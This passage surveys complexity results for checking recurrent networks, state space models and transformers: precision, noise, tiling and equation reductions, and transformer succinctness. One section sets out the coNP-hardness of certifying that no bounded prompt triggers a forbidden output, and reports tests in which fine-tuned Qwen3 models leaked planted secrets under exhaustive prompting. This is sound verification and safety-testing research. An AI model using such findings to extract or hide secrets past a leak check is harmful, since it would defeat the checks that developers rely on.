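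Alsmann, Noori and Lange also prove that no diagonal model with a fixed number of bits and non-negative gates can recognise the words that consist of an even number of a's. When the same token keeps arriving, each coordinate of the first layer follows h → g·h + i with constant g ≥ 0 and i. Its value only rises or only falls, and since it has finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input and settles in the same way, as does every later layer. The model therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long words of a's, whether their length is even or odd. Time-invariant models can recognise this language with a gate that swaps two coordinates at every step.

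Unlike the floors, this limit applies directly to trained models, because it holds for every choice of weights. It is less restrictive in practice, because a 16-bit counter can count to 65,535 before it stops changing, and a feedforward network with a few dozen units can extract the last binary digit of the count. A diagonal model can therefore be correct on every word up to that length. The limit also depends on the condition on the gates, since a gate of −1 flips the sign of the state at every token and so separates even lengths from odd ones.

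### Turing-completeness and precision

Recurrent networks' reputation for unlimited computing power goes back to *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), in which Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, and that 1,058 units are enough for a universal one. The network reads the input once, then keeps updating for as long as the computation takes, with about four updates per machine step.

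Each half of the machine's tape becomes a stack, which the network stores as one number q with the base-4 digits 1 (for the symbol 0) and 3 (for the symbol 1). With σ(x) as the function that cuts x off below 0 and above 1, the stack operations are:

- Add a symbol: q/4 + 1/4 or q/4 + 3/4
- Read the top symbol: σ(4q − 2)
- Remove the top symbol: 4q − 1 or 4q − 3

The network also has to choose between removing a symbol and leaving the stack alone, which looks like a multiplication by a control bit c. Siegelmann and Sontag avoid the product. If i is the top symbol, the sum

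σ(4q − 2i + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

removes the symbol when c = 1 and equals q when c = 0, because a large negative term switches off one of the two units. This is again a nonlinearity inside the loop doing the work that a state space model leaves to its gate.

The construction needs numbers of unlimited length. Each stack symbol takes two binary digits, so a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant bits, can hold about 26 symbols. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that a Turing machine can simulate a recurrent network on an input of length n using memory proportional to the larger of s and log n, where s is the number of bits per number. The 1992 network's unbounded memory therefore comes entirely from the digits of its numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag note that if the units are hard thresholds, which output only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states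 and is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

Bollig's proof that model satisfiability is undecidable for recurrent ReLU networks also needs unlimited precision. In the proof, the networks simulate probabilistic automata, which are finite-state machines that move between states at random. The network tracks the probability of each state, and these probabilities can gain digits with every token.

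### Noise

Noise in the stored values also removes most of this power. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen consider any system with a bounded set of states in which random noise disturbs the state after each step. They require the probability of a correct answer to exceed 1/2 by a fixed margin. Under a mild continuity condition on the noise, however small the noise is, such a system can recognise only regular languages, which are the languages of finite automata. Conversely, for every regular language, some recurrent network recognises it without error if the noise stays within a small enough bound.

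That second result requires the noise never to move a value by more than the bound. Gaussian noise occasionally moves a value further, and Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that networks with such noise can recognise far fewer languages. Apart from finitely many short words, whether a word belongs to the language can depend only on its last r symbols, for some fixed r. For example, a network can still recognise the words that end with 0, but not those that begin with 0.

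Their proof shows how the memory fades. Gaussian noise can take the system from any state to the neighbourhood of any other, though perhaps with only a small probability, so the distributions of the next state from two different starting points overlap by at least some fraction c. Each step therefore shrinks the difference between the distributions by a factor of 1 − c. If c is 1%, the difference is below 0.0001, out of a maximum of 2, after 1,000 more symbols, and the state no longer reliably indicates what the first symbol was.

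The results on state space models differ in how much precision they need:

- Undecidability disappears on any hardware with a fixed number of bits, since the problem is then in PSPACE.
- PSPACE-hardness survives in digital hardware, because six bits are enough and the gadgets allow for rounding.
- NP-hardness for words of limited length survives even Gaussian noise, at least for recurrent networks in general. Maass and Sontag show how to make a feedforward circuit of threshold gates resistant to noise by scaling up its weights, with no extra gates, and a circuit of this kind can check a sum of columns.

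The construction for temporal logic would fail on long words in analog hardware, even under small noise, because it would lack the digital rounding that returns a stored bit to exactly 0 or 1 after every step. A linear recurrence with a gate of 1 preserves any error along with the bit, and φ can't correct the state because its output never feeds back into it. If each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the accumulated error after 2,500 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5, enough to confuse 0 with 1. The theorem of Maass and Orponen doesn't apply directly to the Minsky counters, whose values are unbounded, but the counters accumulate errors in the same way, so a zero test eventually can't distinguish 0 from 1.

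## Tiling problems inside a transformer

Each position in a transformer can attend directly to any other position, whereas a state space model carries information about earlier tokens only in its state. Sälzer and colleagues used this ability to build transformers that check tilings. Their construction proves that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one word.

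### Hard and softmax attention

Their models are encoders, which read the whole word at once and give one verdict. They left out transformers that also write text, because most questions about those are easily seen to be undecidable. (Softmax transformers with a chain of thought, meaning intermediate tokens that the model writes and then reads, are Turing-complete, as Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025).)

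An encoder has the transformer layers described in the opening section. Its positional embedding turns each symbol and its position into the first vector for that position. In each layer, an attention head at position i computes a score for every position j from the vectors at i and j, and a normalisation rule turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head applies a linear map to the vectors and returns their weighted average. A layer may have several heads, and its feedforward network combines the old vector with the heads' outputs.

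The literature uses three normalisation rules:

| Rule | Weights | Example: scores 0, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | e to the power of the score, divided by the sum of these powers | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| Average-hard attention | equal shares for all positions with the highest score | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Unique hard attention | everything to one highest position, such as the leftmost | 1, 0, 0 |

Sälzer and colleagues use average-hard attention, while practical models use softmax. The two can differ greatly on long input words. If one position scores 0 and the other 999 score −1, average-hard attention gives the top position all the weight, while softmax gives it less than 0.3%.

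### A computation laid out as tiles

An octant tiling fills a triangle whose rows contain one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. An instance of the problem lists the kinds of tile, the pairs allowed side by side and the pairs allowed one above the other. It also specifies a start tile, which must fill row 0, and a final tile, which must be at the right end of the last row. The triangle can have any number of rows.

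Take three kinds of tile, a, b and c, with a as the start and c as the final tile. Side by side, the instance allows aa, bb and ac. Vertically, it allows b above a and a above b. The smallest solution has three rows:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | a | a | c |
| Row 1 | b | b | |
| Row 0 | a | | |

Written from row 0 upwards, it is the word "a b b a a c".

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary instance has a solution, because tilings can describe computations. Row i holds the tape of a Turing machine after i steps. The machine starts at the left end of its tape and moves at most one cell per step, so the growing rows always have enough room. Each tile stands for three adjacent cells. The horizontal rule makes overlapping triples agree, and the vertical rule allows only legal steps of the machine. A solution then exists exactly when the machine halts.

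The triangle also suits a transformer because a tile's row and column depend only on its position in the word. In a rectangular grid, they would also depend on the grid's width, which the transformer would have to compute from the input.

### Four layers

The embedding of the symbol at position i contains its tile's number, the position i, the sum Tᵢ = 1 + 2 + … + i, a constant 1, and a flag that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere.

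Layer 1 finds the row. From position 2 onwards, the row of position i is the number of sums Tⱼ (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) that are at most i − 1. The head gives position j the score

−relu(Tⱼ − (i − 1))

which is 0 if Tⱼ is at most i − 1 and negative otherwise. At position 5, positions 1 and 2 share the highest score, since T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 3 are at most 4. The head averages the flag over these two positions and gets 1/2, the reciprocal of the row.

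Layer 2 recovers the row number from its reciprocal. It scores position j by −|j/2 − 1|, which is highest at j = 2, and fetches 2 and T₂ = 3 from that position. The column is i − 1 − T₂ = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1, so position 5 is in row 2, column 1.

Layer 3 has three heads, which fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile directly above. For position i, their targets are i − 1, i + 1 and i + row + 1. Each head scores position j by the negative of its distance from the target, so if the target lies outside the word, the head returns the nearest position inside it. A position is therefore the first if the previous-tile head returns that same position, and the last if the next-tile head does.

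| Position | Tile | Row, column | Next tile to compare | Tile above to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0, 0 | none (end of row) | position 2: b |
| 2 | b | 1, 0 | position 3: b | position 4: a |
| 3 | b | 1, 1 | none (end of row) | position 5: a |
| 4 | a | 2, 0 | position 5: a | none (last row) |
| 5 | a | 2, 1 | position 6: c | none (last row) |
| 6 | c | 2, 2 | none (end of row) | none (last row) |

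The feedforward network of layer 3 applies gadgets that output 0 for a pass and 1 for a violation:

- The first position must hold the start tile and the last position the final tile.
- At the last position, the row and column numbers must be equal, so that the last row is complete.
- If the column number is below the row number, the tile and its successor must be an allowed horizontal pair.
- If the tile fetched from above really is in a higher row, the two must be an allowed vertical pair.

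Layer 4 averages the violations over all positions to get v. The encoder outputs relu(1 − v) and accepts only if this is exactly 1. The word "a b b a a c" gives v = 0, so the encoder accepts it. The word "a b b b a c" breaks the horizontal rule once (b next to a) and the vertical rule once (b above b). This gives v = 2/6 and an output of 2/3, so the encoder rejects it.

Attention retrieves the tiles to compare, and the feedforward network checks whether they are allowed together. The attention scores don't depend on which tile a position holds, so any two words of the same length produce the same attention weights, whether or not they encode correct tilings. Switching to a different tiling problem changes only the gadgets for the allowed pairs and for the start and final tiles. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides the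 work in the same way to simulate a finite automaton. Hard attention retrieves stored information from one position back, then two, then four, and a feedforward network combines the automaton's steps.

The published construction misplaces the first tile. Every sum Tⱼ is positive, so every score at position 1 is negative. The head selects the least negative score, which puts the tile in row 1 instead of row 0. The gadgets then treat the first two tiles as horizontal neighbours and reject "a b b a a c", because ab is not an allowed pair. Numbering the positions from 0 and adjusting the scores in layers 1 and 2 fixes the error, so the theorems still hold.

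### What the theorems cover

With this encoder and some variants of it, Sälzer and colleagues prove the following about model satisfiability:

| Arithmetic and limits | Embedding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | must allow i and Tᵢ | undecidable |
| Log-precision | must allow i and Tᵢ | undecidable |
| Word length limited, limit in unary | must allow i and Tᵢ | NP-complete |
| Word length limited, limit in binary | must allow i and Tᵢ | NEXPTIME-complete |
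| Fixed-width | periodic | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width | arbitrary | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

All the hardness results assume average-hard attention and allow the attention scores to pass through a small ReLU network. The upper bound for periodic embeddings also holds for softmax attention.

The undecidability here is one-sided. A program that tries all words in order of length will find an accepted word if one exists, but no program can confirm, for every encoder that accepts nothing, that no such word exists.

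Restricting the transformer to log-precision doesn't avoid the lower bound, because the construction needs no more precision than that. For a word of n tiles, the whole numbers it uses grow no faster than a fixed power of n, and the fractions it must tell apart are no finer than about 1/n. About 4·log₂ n bits are enough, or roughly 80 bits for a million tiles.

Limiting the word length makes the problem decidable. Its complexity class then depends on whether the limit is written in unary or binary, as the opening section explains. The encoder depends only on the tiling rules, so it is the same for every limit. A 40-digit binary limit allows about 10¹² tiles, enough for a computation of almost 1.5 million steps. Each additional digit doubles the number of tiles, so short instances can describe exponentially long computations.

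For fixed-width arithmetic, the upper bound comes from shortening accepted words, as it does for state space models. An embedding is periodic in the sense of the theorem if it is the sum of a vector for the symbol and a vector for the position, and the position vectors repeat after p steps. Two positions with the same symbol and the same place in the cycle then start with equal vectors. Each position attends to the entire word, so their vectors stay equal in every layer. Apart from the last position, the encoder can respond only to how often each combination of symbol and place occurs. Fixed-width sums have finitely many possible values, so a long enough word contains a stretch whose removal leaves all the sums as they were. Cutting out such stretches leaves an accepted word of at most exponential length. (The printed proof compares attention weights after division. It should compare the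 running sums, since different sums can round to the same weight.)

Sälzer and colleagues have no matching lower bound for periodic embeddings. Without an external limit on length, the encoder has to reject words with too many rows, which seems to need a period as long as the longest permitted word. The period counts towards the encoder's size, so the translation would no longer be efficient. An arbitrary embedding avoids this problem, but then the NEXPTIME upper bound no longer follows, because the period can be exponential in the number of bits. The exact complexity is open in both cases.

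"Fixed-width" here means that each encoder uses a fixed number of bits, but the hardness proof uses wider numbers for larger instances, about 6·log₂ n bits for n rows. By this count, the construction reaches about 1,300 rows with 64-bit numbers and five rows with 16-bit numbers. The theorem therefore establishes little about encoders whose number format stays the same as instances grow.

### How much depends on the special assumptions

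The construction relies heavily on the embedding, which supplies the sums Tᵢ needed to locate a tile in a triangle. The embedding's entries grow without limit as the word gets longer, whereas the sine and cosine embeddings in the original transformer stay between −1 and 1.

The ReLU network inside the scores is also unusual, since ordinary attention uses a plain product of two vectors. The neighbour-fetching heads don't need the extra network, provided that the earlier layers pass Tⱼ along. For a target position t,

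(2t + 1)·j − 2·Tⱼ = t² − (t − j)²

and the left side is a product of a vector known at position i with the vector (j, Tⱼ). Like −|t − j|, it is highest at j = t. The head in layer 1 is different, because it relies on the network to make many positions tie.

Hard attention is most important in layer 2, where the right position's score is higher than its neighbours' by only 1 divided by the row number. In row 1,000 the difference is 0.001, so softmax would give the neighbouring positions almost the same weight. Multiplying all scores by a constant only postpones the failure to a later row. Sälzer and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for softmax. They expect that simpler embeddings would require richer attention.

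The construction also relies on averaging over ties, which produces the fraction that identifies the row and combines the violations at the end. With unique hard attention, which selects one position instead of averaging, model satisfiability is decidable, though EXPSPACE-complete.

### Equations instead of tilings

A later paper, *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025), removes both the special embedding and hard attention. It proves that model satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can't check a tiling because it can't distinguish "a b" from "b a" (an end marker always occupies the last position). Its output can depend only on how often each letter occurs, but that is enough to make the problem undecidable.

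The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no such algorithm exists. In the reduction, the letter counts of a word encode a candidate solution, and the transformer checks whether it solves the equation.

Consider the equation x²y = 12. A new variable z splits it into two equations of degree 2, z = x² and zy = 12. The letters a, b and c stand for x, y and z, so any word with two a's, three b's and four c's proposes x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4. With the end marker, it has ten tokens. The transformer checks it as follows:

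- In layer 1, all scores are 0, so attention computes plain averages. Every position receives the frequencies of a, b and c, which are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and that of the end marker, which is 0.1.
- The feedforward network multiplies a frequency u by a bit v, which is 1 at the positions of a chosen letter and 0 elsewhere. It does so with relu(u − (1 − v)), which equals u if v = 1 and 0 if v = 0.
- Layer 2 averages the results. To square the frequency of a, the two a positions hold 0.2 and the other eight hold 0, so the average is 0.4/10 = 0.04, which is x²/100.
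- The other products arise in the same way. They include z/100 = 0.04, zy/100 = 0.12 and, from the end marker, 1/100 = 0.01.
- The output network checks that 0.04 − 0.04 and 0.12 − 12·0.01 are both less than 0.01 away from 0.

The tolerance of 0.01 causes no mistakes. If whole numbers violate an equation, the two sides differ by at least 1, which becomes at least 0.01 after division by 100.

Because all scores are equal, softmax and average-hard attention give the same weights. The second layer is necessary in the average-hard case because, with one layer and no positions, these transformers can express only linear conditions on the counts, so satisfiability is decidable. For softmax with one layer, it is not known whether satisfiability is decidable.

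Precision still matters because, on a word of n letters, the transformer must recognise differences of about 1/n², which log-precision allows but a fixed number of bits does not. An embedding without positions is periodic with period 1, so the earlier NEXPTIME upper bound applies once the arithmetic is fixed-width.

The weights in this construction are still set by hand. To see whether training can find something similar, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax encoders without positional encodings to recognise words in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The training set had 500,000 words of up to 500 letters. Accuracy was about 99% on new words of the same lengths and between 94% and 97% on words of 501 to 1,000 letters.

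These results are weaker evidence for learned multiplication than they seem. For k = 5 and words of 501 to 1,000 letters, the rule amounts to "at least four a's", because three a's allow only 3⁵ = 243 b's, which is always too few, and four allow 1,024, which is always enough. For k = 2, the required number of a's rises slowly from 22 to 32 over the same range, so a linear rule in the word length would come close. An encoder could therefore score well without computing powers. The undecidability proof requires exact answers at every length, which an accuracy of 94% doesn't provide.

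Undecidability limits what one can guarantee about training. C-RASP is a small programming language for counting in words, and its programs translate into softmax transformers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that there is no computable bound on how long the training words must be to ensure length generalisation, meaning correct answers on longer words, for all C-RASP programs of a given size. If there were such a bound, two programs of that size that agree on all words up to the bound would agree on every word. An algorithm could then decide whether two programs are equivalent by testing finitely many words, but equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable. The paper does give an exponential bound for a weaker class of transformers with very low precision.

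### Avoiding an output on all inputs of bounded length

Developers often want to know that no prompt up to some maximum length triggers a forbidden output. For the tiling encoders, this question is coNP-complete by the NP-completeness result, because it is the complement of asking whether some short word is accepted. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves the same for a much simpler architecture, which has two layers of softmax-style attention with one head each, no feedforward layers and log-precision arithmetic. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

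The reduction starts from MAX-CUT, the problem of deciding whether one can split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that at least K edges run between the groups. The prompt contains one free bit per vertex, which names its group, and then two fixed scratch tokens for every pair of vertices. If an edge joins vertices u and v, the two scratch tokens compute, up to a tiny error,

−0.3/(3 + xᵤ + xᵥ) and 0.48/(4 + xᵤ + xᵥ)

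The denominators come from attention, which divides by the sum of all weights. A bit of 1 has twice the weight of a bit of 0, and two fixed tokens near the start of the prompt contribute the rest of the sum.

| Bits of the two vertices | First scratch token | Second scratch token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.100 | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.075 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| 1 and 1 | −0.060 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

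The sum is 0.001 higher exactly when the edge runs between the groups. In the second layer, the last token averages all scratch tokens, and the readout compares the result with a threshold. In a triangle graph, the scratch values add up to 0.060 plus 0.001 for each edge between the groups. At most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the largest total is 0.062. For K = 2, the threshold corresponds to a total of 0.0615, so some prompts exceed it and produce the forbidden output. For K = 3, it corresponds to 0.0625, which no prompt can reach, so the forbidden output never occurs.

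Unlike the tiling encoder, this construction has no feedforward network to perform checks. Instead, the division inside attention supplies the nonlinearity that detects whether two bits differ.

With a single attention layer and one head, the readout has the form β + A/B, where A and B are sums with a separate term for each token and B is positive. The forbidden output occurs when A + βB is positive, so an algorithm can pick the worst token at each position independently. Two heads in one layer already make the problem coNP-complete, but the output may exceed the threshold by only an exponentially small amount. With two layers, the problem is also hard, and the guaranteed margin shrinks only polynomially. For a graph of 100 vertices, that margin is still only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, far too small for 16-bit arithmetic.

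Since the graph is built into the weights, every graph needs a different transformer, and Feng and Stiller note that the result doesn't show hardness for one fixed pretrained model. Another of their theorems does show hardness for a single network with fixed weights, a hand-built decoder with a chain of thought. The problem's input is the start of the prompt, which contains a logical formula, and a number of bits. Deciding whether every continuation of that length avoids the forbidden token is coNP-complete.

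For trained models, Feng and Stiller tested every prompt in a small set. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 language models to contain invented secrets and tested 48 combinations of a secret and a model version on 4,096 prompts each. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt revealed the secret. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41% of those combinations. If only one prompt leaks, a tester needs to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

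Even the results of these complete tests hold only for the way the models were run. When Feng and Stiller processed the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, a 31st combination leaked. In 16 control cases without fine-tuning, about a third of the 65,536 outputs changed, though none leaked. The theorems assume that the weights and the input determine the output, but on real hardware the output can also depend on how the prompts are grouped.

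## Very large counters inside a small transformer

The octant encoder of Sälzer and colleagues computes a tile's row and column from its position number, so its embedding has to supply numbers that grow with the length of the word. A transformer doesn't need such numbers if the word labels every tile with its column, because the transformer then only has to check the labels. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin use this idea to prove that model satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. They prove the same for equivalence, the problem of deciding whether two such transformers accept the same words.

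EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, so every algorithm that always answers correctly needs more than polynomial memory on some transformers. This lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

These transformers have no positional embedding. In the version used for the hardness proof, an attention head at position i can attend only to earlier positions (strict future masking). It attends to the one with the highest score, or to the most recent if several tie.

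### Counting from 0000 to 1111

Bergsträßer and colleagues begin with a small program that accepts only words of this form:

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … # 1111 b #

Each of the 16 blocks contains a four-bit counter, one of the letters a, b or c, and the separator #. Successive letters must form one of the pairs ab, ba, bc or cb, so the letter is b in every second block and either a or c in each of the other eight. The program accepts exactly 512 words, each 96 symbols long.

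The counters are binary numbers with the most significant bit on the left, so bit 1 is the rightmost bit, next to the letter. The position of # reads bit 1 by attending to the most recent 0 or 1. Every bit position copies the bit to its left in the same way. Another lookup from # then fetches the bit copied at bit 1's position, which is bit 2, and two more lookups fetch bits 3 and 4.

Adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its right end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the rest alone. The program therefore compares the bits at each # with those at the previous #, and checks that for some k:

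- bits 1 to k − 1 have changed from 1 to 0,
- bit k has changed from 0 to 1, and
- all higher bits are the same as before.

The step from 0011 to 0100 passes with k = 3:

| | Bit 4 | Bit 3 | Bit 2 | Bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous block | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Current block | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition for k = 3 | unchanged | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 |

If the current block were 0101, bit 1 would still be 1 and no value of k would work. (The printed example numbers the bits from the left, which would make the formula reject the step from 0000 to 0001. The full proof in the appendix numbers them from the right, as here.)

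The remaining checks work in the same way. Each letter attends to the most recent letter before it and tests the pair. The first counter must be 0000 and the last 1111. The last position in the word attends to any earlier position where a check failed, and the program rejects the word if one exists.

With N bits instead of four, the program grows only polynomially, but the shortest word it accepts has 2ᴺ blocks.

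### Rows on top of rows

The hardness proof stacks such rows to form a tiling with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. Each tile has a number on each of its four edges, and touching edges must have equal numbers. Edges on the outer border must be numbered 0, and a given final tile must fill the last place of the last row. Deciding whether a correct tiling exists is EXPSPACE-complete, essentially because one row can hold a Turing machine tape with exponentially many cells.

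The word lists the rows from bottom to top, and the counter returns to zero at the start of each row. A tile's left neighbour is in the previous block. The tile below it is in the most recent earlier block with the same counter value, which is 2ᴺ blocks back.

Attention finds that block by giving each earlier # a score equal to the number of counter bits that agree. Suppose N = 2 and the current tile is in column 10 of the second row:

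| Earlier block | Row 1, column 00 | Row 1, column 01 | Row 1, column 10 | Row 1, column 11 | Row 2, column 00 | Row 2, column 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits that agree with 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The head selects column 10 of row 1. From the third row onwards, several earlier blocks have a perfect score, and the tie-breaking rule selects the most recent one, which holds the tile directly below. In the bottom row, no block has a perfect score, so a small ReLU network compares the counters again and skips the vertical check.

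(The printed program has a slip here. It requires the last block both to raise the counter by 1 and to reset it to zero, which is impossible, so it accepts nothing. Changing this "and" to "or" gives the intended check.)

### From B-RASP to attention and ReLU layers

Writing these checks directly as weights would be tedious, so Bergsträßer and colleagues write them in B-RASP, or Boolean RASP. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, introduced this small programming language as a halfway point between transformers and temporal logic. Each step of a program computes one bit for every position of the word. A position-wise step combines earlier bits at the same position with "and", "or" and "not". An attention step has four parts, shown here for the vertical check:

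| Part | Purpose | Vertical check |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | limits which positions are visible | earlier positions |
| Score | states what a match is | a # with the same N counter bits |
| Value | gives the result at the chosen match | do the touching edges agree? |
| Default | gives the result if nothing matches | yes |

The step also specifies whether to choose the leftmost or the rightmost match.

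The position-wise steps become ReLU layers, with the same gadgets for "not" and "and" as in the state space models. An attention step becomes an attention layer, followed by ReLU layers that evaluate the result. The score has to be a product of two vectors, and for two bits x and y the expression

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

is such a product. It equals 1 if the bits agree and 0 if they don't. Adding it up over all N bits counts the agreements, and an extra term subtracts 1 at every position that isn't a #. Only a true match can then reach the score N.

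The program compares bits only for equality, which helps keep the transformer small. B-RASP allows arbitrary conditions on pairs of positions. Yang and colleagues show how to rewrite these so that each depends only on the position attended to, but the rewritten program may be exponentially larger, which would make the reduction fail.

The construction also needs very little precision. The stored values are bits or sums of a few bits, and the scores lie between −1 and N, so signed 8-bit integers are enough for N = 127, which gives a grid with 2¹²⁷ columns.

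### Why exponential memory is enough

For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic. The translation works because the numbers inside the transformer stay short. Unique hard attention copies one vector unchanged, and the layer then applies a fixed linear map to the copy and the position's own vector. Each layer adds a limited number of bits to the numbers, so the total added over all layers is polynomial in the transformer's size. The attention scores can be longer because they multiply two vectors, but they only determine which position's vector is copied and are not passed to the next layer.

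Vectors of polynomial length can take at most exponentially many values. For each layer and each possible vector v, the translation produces a formula that is true exactly where the layer outputs v. In an attention layer, the output depends on the position's own vector u and the copied vector w. For every pair (u, w) that results in v, the formula states that:

- the current position has the vector u,
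- some earlier position has the vector w, and no position before that one has a higher score, and
- every position between the two has a lower score.

Temporal logic can express this with "since", the past-time counterpart of "until". The formula contains no arithmetic, because each score depends on only two vectors and the translator can compare all the scores in advance.

The finished formula is exponentially long. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in its length, so the whole procedure uses exponential memory. Yang and colleagues had already translated these transformers into temporal logic, but their formulas could be doubly exponentially long, which would give a weaker bound.

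The argument extends easily to equivalence. An algorithm can check whether two transformers are equivalent by translating both into formulas and comparing them. Equivalence is also at least as hard as model satisfiability, because a transformer accepts some word exactly when it is not equivalent to one that accepts nothing.

Checking state space models with a constant number of bits takes only polynomial memory, because they can't look back at earlier tokens.

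### The shortest accepted word

The proof also shows how compactly transformers can describe some languages. The succinctness of a language in a formalism is the number of bits in its smallest description there. One formalism is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some family of languages, the smallest descriptions in the second are exponentially larger than those in the first.

The comparisons start from small transformers that accept only enormously long words. To see how such a transformer is possible, read each row of the grid as one binary number with 2ᴺ bits, and require every row to be 1 larger than the row below. Neighbouring tiles can check this if each tile holds a bit and, where needed, a "flip" mark:

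- The rightmost tile of a row always has the mark. Any other tile has it exactly when its right neighbour is a marked 1.
- Above a marked tile, the bit is the opposite one. Above an unmarked tile, it is the same.

For N = 2, the first four rows are:

| Row | Column 00 | Column 01 | Column 10 | Column 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0, flip | 1, flip | 1, flip |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, flip |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0, flip | 1, flip |
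| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, flip |

For N = 2, if the bottom row must be all 0s and the top row all 1s, the smallest tiling has 16 rows, and the shortest accepted word has 256 symbols. For N = 5, the smallest tiling has 2³² rows of 32 tiles, and the shortest accepted word has almost 10¹² symbols. Increasing N by 1 squares the number of rows, while the transformer grows only polynomially. Bergsträßer and colleagues obtain the same effect from a Turing machine that counts on a tape of 2ⁿ cells, and their shortest accepted word has length at least 2^(2ⁿ).

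They describe this as transformers counting up to 2^(2ⁿ), but the transformer only checks a count that the word supplies.

Other formalisms need large descriptions to force such long words:

| Formalism | Length of the shortest accepted word | Size needed for 2^(2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton with s states | less than s, because a shortest path never repeats a state | more than 2^(2ⁿ) states |
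| Recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits | less than 2^(kD), its number of states | more than 2ⁿ bits of state |
| Temporal-logic formula of size s | at most exponential in s | at least proportional to 2ⁿ |

Transformers with unique hard attention are therefore doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata. They are also exponentially more succinct than temporal logic and fixed-precision recurrent networks, including state space models.

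Every temporal logic formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger, so formulas have no comparable size advantage over transformers. For example, to evaluate "p since q", an attention head finds the most recent position where q is true or p is false, and returns the value of q there.

### Fewer languages, shorter descriptions

These transformers can be this compact even though they recognise fewer languages than recurrent networks do. Yang and colleagues proved that they recognise exactly the star-free languages, whereas recurrent networks with fixed precision can recognise every regular language. For example, no transformer of this kind, however large, can check for an even number of a's, which a two-state automaton can do. But expressivity concerns only which languages a formalism can describe, not how long the descriptions are, so a formalism can describe one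 language very briefly and be unable to describe another.

Transformers need less space than recurrent networks for languages that require looking things up. Consider words made of blocks, each an N-bit key followed by a value of 0 or 1, in which a repeated key must always have the same value as before. A transformer can check this with a number of parts polynomial in N by finding the most recent block with the same key and comparing the two values. A recurrent network can't look back, so it must store the value of every key it has read in case that key returns. After 2ᴺ different keys, its state must distinguish all 2^(2ᴺ) possible combinations of values.

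For N = 10, that is 1,024 bits of state, and a deterministic automaton needs 2¹⁰²⁴ states. The words that force this many states have only about 12,300 symbols, so the gap already appears on words short enough to write down.

However, this measure of size leaves out the memory a model uses while it runs, and the transformer needs more of it despite its shorter description. The transformer has to keep vectors for all 12,300 tokens so that it can look back at them, while the recurrent network's 1,024 bits would fit in 64 numbers of 16 bits each.

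The paper received an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praise its "strong conceptual message" despite critiques that they don't describe. They hope it will prompt more theoretical and experimental work on succinctness.

### Softmax attention

The paper's abstract attributes these results to "fixed-precision transformers", but the lower bounds are for unique hard attention and rely on finding the most recent match. Softmax attention with fixed precision can't do that in general. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) combines its own proofs with a result by Li and Cotterell to show that future-masked softmax transformers without positional encodings recognise the same languages as hard-attention transformers that always choose the leftmost match.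 Both are strictly weaker than hard-attention transformers that always choose the rightmost match.

Leftmost and rightmost heads differ because the first match is the same from every position after it, while the most recent match depends on the current position. A rightmost head can find the leftmost match in two steps, by marking every match that has another before it and then finding the unmarked one. Leftmost heads can't do the reverse, and can't even read the symbol immediately before the current position. The hardness proof uses rightmost matches both to read the counter bits and to find the tile below.

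Choosing the leftmost match also makes checking easier. The translation into temporal logic then needs only the operator "at some earlier position", and satisfiability for such formulas is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that model satisfiability for transformers with only future masking and leftmost matches is in NEXPTIME.

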